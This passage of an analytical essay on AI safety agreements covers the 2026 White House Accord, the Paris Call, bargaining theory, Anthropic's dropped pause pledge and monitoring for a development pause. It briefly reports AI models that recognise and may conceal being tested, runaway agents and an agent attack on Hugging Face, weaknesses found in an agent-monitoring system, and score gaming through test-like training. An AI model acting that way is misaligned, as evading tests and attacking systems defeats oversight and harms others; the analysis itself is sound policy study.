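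Much of the criticism concerned the Accord's statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, says that any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. Martin found "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards. The agreements his office negotiated had to be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced, and by that test the Accord contains good ideas but no binding obligations.

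Martin's reading is a little too harsh on the wording, because the closing passage does make a promise. It adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But the promise is unclear enough that a company could keep it to the letter with very weak controls. Nautilus reports that Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, told readers that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope of their own oversight.

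Martin also objects that a company will move staff and computing power to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. Better drafting of the Accord would not resolve this objection. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion, and the Accord did nothing to change the relative returns on safety and capability spending for it or its rivals.

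The administration replied to part of this criticism on December 3, when its AI task force met the six companies and agreed deadlines with them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board committee has the softest wording. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

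These dates make compliance with the Accord easier to verify, because a journalist can ask whether a company had hired an auditor by December 31. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired a small firm on December 30 and gave it little access would have met the hiring deadline.

The companies may have reasons to cooperate outside the text. The Federal Trade Commission disclosed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over their handling of runaway AI agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary blog. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. Companies under investigation by his agency probably want to avoid missing a deadline.

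### Who went to Paris

The Paris Call has about as little force as the Accord, but it attracted a different group. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office listed ten companies, six governments and four civil-society organisations. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. At least four of them had already backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September, so the Call added at most two new governments.

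The Call's duties differ from the Accord's mainly in how much becomes public. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. Under the Call, developers tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Signatories publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public collection. The evaluations cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Governments also promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, while the Accord has no equivalent government duties.

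Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted their absence but included no explanation from either company. Meta's absence is unsurprising because it had already refused to sign the EU code. The burden of the duties does less to explain Google's absence, because Google had already accepted heavier duties, backed by fines, under that code. Google may have seen little value in joining a club that lacked the American government and several of its main competitors. In the participation model, low coverage alone can keep a developer out, and each large developer that stays out lowers coverage for the next one deciding whether to join. Google may also have preferred not to endorse a French text that the US government had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting.

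Microsoft made the opposite choice. Satya Nadella went to the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon or Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Six weeks later Microsoft signed in Paris. It is very unlikely to have accepted independent evaluation there after rejecting it in Washington, so something other than the burden of evaluation probably decided at least one of these choices.

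The British and Japanese governments also took part in the meeting but are not on the Canadian list of signatories. Libnanews reports that Britain wanted to advance international standards during its 2027 G20 presidency, and that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Neither remark is a refusal to sign, and the Call remains open to new signatories.

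### Why good compliance can be bad news

Even if all six companies have met every date in the Accord by February 2027, the Accord might not be a success. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, explains why. They were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states usually obey their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. These scholars concluded that most violations come from vague terms or a lack of administrative capacity, and that help and discussion work better than threats.

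Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance with such treaties is high without punishment, but we can't infer from this what would happen under more demanding ones. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. A party gains more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so a deeper agreement needs a stronger penalty.

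The developer's compliance condition from the participation model makes the point in numbers. At the baseline, the cost of the rules and the gain from breaking them came to 0.55 together, hiding a violation cost 0.10, and a fine of F deterred cheating by 0.44F. Let d stand for depth, with d = 1 for those rules, and suppose that the 0.55 grows in proportion to d while everything else stays fixed. The developer then complies when

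0.55d < 0.10 + 0.44F.

With no fine, the agreement's depth, d, has to be below 0.18. If a violation brings only bad publicity worth 0.3, d can rise to about 0.42. With the original fine of 1.46, it can rise to 1.35. A penalty-free agreement at a depth of 0.1 and a well-enforced one at a depth of 1.3 both have perfect compliance, so counting violations alone cannot distinguish them, although the second demands thirteen times as much.

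Depth measures how much a standard changes what developers do, but a small change can still be valuable. If all developers reported incidents in the same format, it would take each of them very little effort, and a regulator could compare their reports for the first time. The Paris Call's common format for test results may turn out to be such a change.

### Which duties went beyond existing practice?

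Measuring an agreement's depth requires knowing what each company would have done without it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, so the main deadline in the Seoul commitments required nothing new of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit of February 2025. That timing suggests that the deadline affected at least when these three published, but it is little evidence of whether they trained any model differently.

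The EU code probably has the most depth of the four. Frontier developers already tested their models, but they did not previously have to send a regulator a report within days of a serious incident or a documented decision on every large-scale risk. The existence of a fine also fits the theory, since a shallow code would hardly need one. But fines alone do not prove depth, and a developer could make the code much shallower by using its exemptions from independent evaluation generously.

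AI Central argues that the Accord has no depth, because every signatory already ran safety teams, commissioned outside evaluations and had some board oversight. Outside testing certainly predates the Accord. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements that let it examine models before and after release. In August the White House discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others its plan for vetting new models, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

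AI Central seems to overstate its case slightly, for two reasons. First, the December statement has the companies "form" a team and "hire" an auditor, which would be odd if all six already had both. Nvidia, whose main business is chips, seems the most likely to have lacked one of them. Second, the Accord's auditor has a different job from the government's testers. CAISI examines a model, while the auditor examines whether the company's own monitoring works. Companies had some experience of this, since METR had audited several of the agent incidents, but a standing auditor for all six would be new, though how new depends on what the auditors get to see.

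The public collection of test results and the shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris could both go beyond current practice. Developers already publish safety reports, each in its own format and with its own choice of tests. But without a timetable, a signatory can put off the parts it would find burdensome.

None of the four texts limits the pace of development, which was the subject of Amodei's essay. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the Accord does not mention pace. The most expensive act of restraint that week was OpenAI's unilateral decision not to release its model GPT 6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. If a company already holds back models it considers dangerous, a later agreement on releases has depth only if it makes the company hold back a model it would otherwise have released.

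### What a signature tells us about the limit

A company that signs a standard prefers it to staying out, so the strictest standard it would accept is at least as strict as the one it signed. That may still be very lax. Suppose a developer signs a text at 1 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of stringency and refuses one at 5. Its limit could be anywhere between the two. The government in that example needed at least 2, so there is no zone of agreement if the developer's limit is 1.5, but the zone runs from 2 to 4.5 if its limit is 4.5. The developer would have the same record of signing and refusing in both cases, so that record can't establish whether an agreement is possible.

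Signatures are even weaker evidence of what each company would accept when several sign together. Suppose the strictest texts that six developers would sign rate 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for strictness. A text that all six will sign cannot be stricter than 1, so the signatures of the two most willing developers show almost nothing about their limits. This could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spent September asking for binding oversight and then signed something much weaker at the end of the month, which AI Central finds suspicious. The two companies may have exaggerated their public demands, but with a president who opposed new rules and a draft written by Meta, the text would have been weak even if both had been sincere.

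The companies' reservation outcomes also changed while they were deciding. On the day of the Accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the FTC's investigation became public a day later. A developer in that position has good reason to want a respectable agreement quickly, so its signature in September doesn't show that it would have accepted the same text a year earlier.

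Refusals narrow the range more, provided that the company explains them. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty suggests that it might accept similar duties if they were clearer or less legally binding, and its part in drafting the Accord is consistent with this. xAI's choice in 2025 is the most informative, because the EU code let it accept one chapter and reject the others. It accepted the safety duties, including the fines, but objected to the copyright rules. If the code had been a single package, xAI might well have refused it, and an observer would have wrongly concluded that it could not accept the safety rules.

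## What happens when a party's real incentives cannot be checked?

Signatures reveal little about a developer's limits, and asking the developer is unreliable, because one that convinces the government that a rule would be ruinously expensive will get a looser rule, whatever the true expense. A government that badly needs a deal, perhaps because an election is near, also gains by acting as if it could do without one. When Google complained in 2025 that the EU's rules could slow down AI in Europe, it may have been describing its real costs, but a company with much lower costs would have had a reason to make the same complaint. Economists use the term private information for what one party knows about its own costs, values or abilities that the others do not.

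### Why talking does not settle it

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. Ignorance of each other's strength or determination can explain war only if something keeps the two sides from resolving it by telling each other. Fearon argues that the obstacle is each side's motive to exaggerate in order to get better terms.

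The same thing can happen in talks on a safety standard. In the earlier example, a standard of stringency s gave the developer 6 − s and the government s − 2. Suppose the developer could move abroad, and the government does not know whether the developer values moving at 1.5 or 3. A developer that values moving at 1.5 will accept any standard up to 4.5, but one that values it at 3 will accept nothing above 3.

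The government makes one final offer. The developer will certainly accept an offer of 3, which gives the government 1. An offer of 4.5 would give the government 2.5, but the developer will accept it only if moving is worth 1.5 to the developer. The tougher offer has the higher expected payoff if the government thinks the chance that moving is worth 1.5 is above 40%. If the government puts that chance at 60%, it expects 1.5 from the tougher offer and runs a 40% risk that the developer leaves, even though both would have preferred a standard such as 2.5 to the developer leaving.

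The developer could announce beforehand that moving is worth 3, but this would achieve nothing, because if the government softened its offer in response, a developer for which moving was worth only 1.5 would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that when making a statement doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff, the other side generally makes the same demand whatever it hears. He allows for exceptions, such as parties that deal with each other often enough to need a reputation. That exception might well apply to a regulator and a developer that releases a new model every few months.

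Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluff. Three days before the foreign minister's warning, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Sometimes a party wants to tell the truth but can't prove it without harming its own position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had revealed its plan of attack, the plan might no longer have worked. An AI developer has a similar problem if it can prove that a safeguard would cripple its next model only by revealing in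 detail how the model works.

Private information makes a breakdown possible but not certain. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* compares using it to explain an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Similarly, the model in the example gives the odds that the tougher offer will fail but cannot forecast the result. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner doubts that shared information would bring agreement, since sports pundits see the same matches and still predict different winners. This objection seems strong for AI, where researchers who have read the same papers disagree widely about the risk of disaster. Two governments could be completely open with each other and still disagree about how much a pause is worth.

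### How many worthwhile deals fail?

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure for which we can calculate how often bargaining fails. Suppose a government wants a developer to host a permanent team of inspectors and can pay in money or computing power. The inspections are worth v to the government and cost the developer c. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Both parties write down a price at the same time. If the government's price is at least as high as the developer's, the inspections go ahead and the government pays the average of the two; otherwise there is no deal.

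A party can do better here by lying than by being honest. Suppose the developer's cost is 0.5 and the government always writes its true value. If the developer writes 0.5, it gets a deal half the time and its expected gain is 0.063. If it writes 0.67, it gets a deal only a third of the time, but the terms are enough better to raise its expected gain to 0.083.

The government has the same temptation to write less than its true value. There is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone, in which both use straight-line rules:

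developer's figure = 2c/3 + 1/4

government's figure = 2v/3 + 1/12

If the developer's cost is 0.5, it asks for 0.583. If it asked for slightly more, it would get half of the increase whenever the government's figure was higher, but it would lose a deal that would have gained it 0.083 whenever the government's figure was only just high enough. At 0.583, the expected gain and loss cancel out.

Under the two rules, the parties agree only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the government's value is 0.8, it writes 0.617 and pays 0.60. If its value is 0.7, it writes 0.55 and there is no deal, although a payment of 0.60 would have left each side 0.10 better off.

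A worthwhile deal exists half the time, since v is as likely to be above c as below it. The chance that v exceeds c by at least 1/4 is (3/4)²/2, or 9/32, so the parties reach a deal 28% of the time. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties lose a smaller share of the value. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the parties would together gain 1/6 on average. In this equilibrium they gain 9/64, which is 84% of that.

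This is reassuring only if the deal affects nobody but the negotiators. A safety standard also protects people outside the negotiations, and they may lose as much when a marginal deal fails as when any other deal does. If every deal is worth the same to them, they lose 44% of the possible benefit, while the negotiators lose only 16%.

### Would a better procedure help?

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal, whether the parties exchange offers, hire a mediator or hold several rounds of sealed bids. The proof applies when two parties bargain over one indivisible thing, both value money in the same way, and neither is averse to risk. The value each places on the thing must also be independent of the other's and able to fall anywhere in a range that overlaps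 with the other's range, so that neither can be sure a worthwhile deal exists. Finally, both must act rationally, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money.

The proof covers all procedures at once by using the revelation principle: any procedure has an equivalent in which both parties report their true values to a mediator, who then carries out what they would have done under the original procedure. The proof therefore only has to establish how much the mediator would need to pay them to report truthfully. If every worthwhile deal is to go ahead, a developer with a cost of 0.5 must expect to gain at least 0.125, or it would do better to claim a higher cost. But 0.125 is the whole expected gain from dealing with that developer. The same is true of the government, so the mediator would have to give the two parties, in total, twice the expected gains from their deals.

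An outsider can remove the problem by paying the shortfall, which is 1/6 on average. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the government pays 0.5, the developer receives 0.8, and the outsider pays the 0.3 difference. Each party's report then affects whether there is a deal but not how much that party pays or receives in it, so neither has a reason to lie.

A subsidy of 0.167 adds only 0.026 to the two parties' gains from their deals, so it would make little sense for their benefit alone. But it also raises the chance of a deal from 28% to 50%, so the outsider comes out ahead if each additional deal is worth more than about 0.76 to it. Countries that can't build frontier models but would suffer from a disaster could in principle pay such a subsidy. They would need to watch for collusion, because a government and a developer that agreed to report a value of 1 and a cost of 0 could collect a subsidy of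 1 every time.

A profit-seeking intermediary has the opposite effect. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker who controls the negotiation would allow a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which happens an eighth of the time. This is a reason to be wary of making a certification company the only route to an agreement.

The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If inspections are certain to be worth at least 0.6 to the government and to cost the developer no more than 0.4, a payment of 0.5 always benefits both. This may be roughly the situation with incident reports, which cost developers little. Private information is more of an obstacle to expensive rules, such as limits on the pace of development, because their cost might exceed their benefit.

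A fixed price also does fairly well. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that it loses at most half of the possible gains if the median cost is below the median value. In the example with inspectors, a fixed payment of 0.5 produces a deal 25% of the time and secures 75% of the gains, compared with 84% from haggling, and neither party can gain by lying. A government that offers every developer the same terms may therefore give up less than it seems to.

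These percentages are not forecasts for real talks. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) points out that international agreements address several connected issues. Nobody knows the range of a developer's possible costs, or whether every value in that range is equally likely.

### Incentives after the signature

A developer's private information still matters after it signs, because its gain from breaking the rules can change. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that each new capability can help justify a share sale or funding round. Anthropic had already sent American regulators a confidential draft of its filing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and was reportedly seeking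 a valuation of $2 trillion.

A share sale could also make a developer more careful, since a scandal in the weeks before the sale would be very expensive. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger. They also can't see how managers settle disputes between researchers who want to start a training run and safety staff who want to delay it.

In the participation model, the developer gained 0.35 by secretly breaking the rules and faced a fine of 1.46. If a coming share sale raised that gain to 0.60, cheating would yield 0.25 and honesty 0.19. A developer that signed in good faith would now cheat, with no change visible from outside. But a regulator that doesn't know the developer's gain can set the fine for the worst case it considers plausible. A fine of 1.6 would deter even this developer and would cost an honest one very little extra. A regulator can therefore deter cheating without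 knowing much about a developer's motives, as long as it can prove that the developer broke the rules.

### Rules about what can be proved

Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 article *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* describes a buyer and a seller who both know what the goods turned out to be worth and what they cost to make, but cannot prove either to a court. Their contract can therefore depend only on what the court can establish, such as whether the goods changed hands. The parties renegotiate once they learn the value and the cost. Each expects the other to capture part of the benefit from its earlier investment, so both tend to invest too little.

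Much of what matters in a safety agreement is hard for outsiders to verify. A developer's staff know whether its best engineers work on safety and whether managers listen to warnings, but a clause requiring the company to "put safety first" would be nearly impossible to enforce. Negotiators therefore use a verifiable proxy, which is something an inspector or court can confirm and that usually accompanies the real aim. Common proxies include test scores, published reports and the appointment of a safety officer.

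When a rule measures safety by a proxy, such as a test score, a developer can comply without making its model safer. Suppose the rule requires a model to score 10 on a safety test, and a developer has ten engineers. Each engineer can raise the score by 1 by making the model safer, or by 2 by training it on questions similar to those in the test, which makes it no safer. A developer that cares only about meeting the rule will assign five engineers to train the model on similar questions and send the other five back to research. If the regulator doubles the required score, the developer will assign all ten to that training, and the model will still be no safer.

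Reports have a similar weakness. In his September essay, Dario Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one. A regulator can check a report's length much more easily than its completeness.

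Tests can also mislead a developer that sincerely wants a safe model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding such suspicions, in which case a good score will become weaker evidence of safety as the stakes rise.

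### What makes a promise informative?

When a party's claims are easy to make and often impossible to prove, it can still reveal something about itself by what it is willing to risk. Fearon's condition is that the signal must carry a risk or loss that might deter a less serious party from sending it. States meet this condition by mobilising troops or by making public threats that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. This is dangerous because a state may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight. Similarly, a developer that wants to prove it would leave a market may have to start withdrawing products.

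An action can be expensive without revealing whether a developer is careful. Suppose a developer gains 0.3 if the public believes it is careful. Hosting outside evaluators lowers a careful developer's payoff by 0.1 because it takes staff time, but lowers a careless one's by 0.5 because the evaluators will find and publish embarrassing things. Only the careful developer will host them, so the public can tell the two apart. If the evaluators had to keep their findings secret, hosting might lower either developer's payoff by only 0.1. Both would then host them, and the public would not learn which one is careful.

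Early evaluations were close to secret. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot, not an audit. The evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to publish their findings, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. A careless developer could have accepted those terms as easily as a careful one.

The access that Anthropic promised in September 2026 is much closer to a costly signal, because a developer with something to hide would risk much more by granting it than one without. The access is permanent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Evaluators may question employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*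 (2026). The company may remove sensitive information, but Amodei wrote that it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that evaluators should also be able to report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training.

Developers do sometimes allow unflattering findings to be published. In October 2026 METR published several weaknesses that two researchers had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. It also published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and one in November.

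The signal still has weak points. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could presumably end it, with damage mainly to its reputation. It also decides what counts as sensitive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dealt with this partly by including a statement from METR that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers then have to trust METR, rather than the companies, about the missing passages.

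Sam Altman's promise to host evaluators at OpenAI also changes what the public can infer. If every developer hosts evaluators, hosting no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and refusing becomes the informative choice. What the evaluators publish then matters more than whether a company let them in.

Hosting evaluators also reveals more about a developer's safety practices than about its willingness to slow down. Infobae points out that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. A company could run an exemplary safety programme, open it to anyone, and still refuse every limit on pace. Employee-level access is therefore probably a costly signal of care, provided that the evaluators can publish freely, but other negotiators learn little from it about the developer's reservation outcome on pace.

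### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required certain safeguards to be in place before its AI models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy.

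Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards on its own. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

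An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's argument that the thresholds in its old policy also created a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Because the evidence was ambiguous, it could have avoided doing so without lying outright.

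In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of explicitly nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. It did not lower any safeguard already in force. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable.

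Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report describing the risk as unacceptable but still justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also object that the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that Anthropic should press harder for regulation if the real problem is that no company can slow down alone. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

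The pledge was never as firm as many people thought. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they criticise it for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and according to its own list of versions, it did so three more times between April and May 2026.

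The change is roughly what the participation condition predicts for a developer that would have to pause alone. It may improve Anthropic's bargaining position, because if a company will restrain itself whatever its rivals do, those rivals have no reason to offer anything in return. Williams and Freund explain that under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is closer to the conditional promises that can bring developers into an agreement together.

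But the way Anthropic made the change weakens its later promises. A public pledge is informative only if abandoning it would hurt whoever made it. If Anthropic lost little by abandoning this one, listeners should give less weight to its next. If it lost a great deal of trust, the pledge met that condition, but other developers now have a reason not to make one like it.

### When is it better not to know?

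More information about how far ahead each side is makes agreement easier only sometimes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the competitor with the highest score always wins. In the extended model, two states trade safety for speed, but the state that is ahead may still lose through bad luck.

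Decisiveness, m, determines how much luck matters, and is the inverse of the technological uncertainty σ in the race model by Roussel and colleagues. If one state leads by 0.1 after both have chosen their safety levels, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

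Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. If public information reveals a wide gap, both states have less reason to cut safety, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. If it reveals that they are nearly level, both cut safety sharply, as in the original model. When m is low, the first effect is stronger and public information lowers the risk of disaster. When m is high and the states are bitter rivals, public information raises that risk. In the main simulation, the change occurs at an m of about 6. A race in which states do not know even their own capability is at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

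They illustrate the argument with four historical cases.

| Gap between the rivals | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Lower risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | Higher risk: the space race after Sputnik |
| Large | Higher risk: American and Soviet long-range missiles | Lower risk: states without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

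The missile race is also an example of misrepresentation that backfired. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give way. Instead, the United States believed it was behind and built faster. It learned the truth in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

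The four cases were chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they can illustrate the theory but cannot test it. The missile case is also a loose fit, because the model is about accidents with a new technology, while the main danger of a large arsenal is war. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players took more risks when they thought they were losing, which gives some separate support to the idea that states do the same.

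Whether publicity would lower the risk from AI depends on how decisive the race is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommended openness for technologies at an early stage, and the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. If Amodei is right that AI systems already help to build their successors, the race may now be more decisive. In the simulation, publicity would raise the risk at an m of 10, which corresponds to the σ of 0.1 in the earlier examples, but would lower it at an m of 5, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two models treat the harm from a disaster differently, but nobody can measure σ precisely enough to tell which case applies to AI.

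This complicates the case for giving evaluators employee-level access, because they will learn how capable a developer's unreleased models are as well as how carefully the developer handles them. It may therefore be sensible to let developers redact capability details but not safety failures.

But secrecy about capability can also hide whether a rival has kept a promise to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would each stop if and only if the others did. When they cannot monitor one another perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping that another will give up first.

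## How much monitoring does an agreement need?

Two governments that agree to pause frontier AI development each need a way to tell whether the other has stopped. More monitoring makes cheating riskier, but a government won't join an agreement if the burden of monitoring cancels out the benefits. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much monitoring would be enough for such a pause and how that amount changes over its course.

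### Enough to deter, cheap enough to join

In the model, each of two countries values its survival at 1 and sole strategic control of AI at a further 4. The two share control equally unless one advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy both values, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

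| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival keeps waiting | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. It could gain another 0.7 from a breakout, a secret advance that the other country fails to answer in time. Both countries therefore race if there is no monitoring.

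Suppose inspectors would discover a continuing violation at a rate of m per month. If m is 0.05, they would take 20 months on average to discover it. They have to discover it within the response window, which is the time a country has to act between a rival's secret violation and the point when the rival's gain becomes decisive. A violation stays hidden for a whole window of w months with probability e^(−mw).

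If inspectors discover the violation in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. This threat is credible because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6. A cheat therefore gets 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if it doesn't, and complying is at least as good when

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383/w.

The compliance condition sets a lower limit on m, the number of findings a month. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.0319. The participation condition sets an upper limit. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The agreement is possible because the lower limit is below the upper limit. At the lower limit, monitoring reduces each country's payoff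 by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing.

This deterrence is weak, because at 0.0319 findings a month a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It deters only because a breakout's expected payoff, 68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0, is 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. A government that worried about being overtaken would probably want better odds, but cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times the most either country would accept. Even at the highest rate they would accept, the chance is 51%. The agreement therefore depends on each government believing that the other has done the same calculations and got similar answers.

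Racing also remains an equilibrium, as in the Trust world described by Roussel and colleagues. Monitoring makes a joint pause possible, but the governments still have to expect each other to pause.

All the payoffs are assumptions, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. There is also no way to convert 0.0319 findings a month into a number of inspectors. The model is useful for its two limits, because any real agreement would have to satisfy both.

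### Why the window shrinks

The follower in the model is six months behind the leader, but it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. About 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up what the leader has already worked out, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes.

During a pause in development, both countries can keep installing chips and use them to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that begins to cheat in month 12 starts with four times as much as one that cheats from the first day. It therefore takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position.

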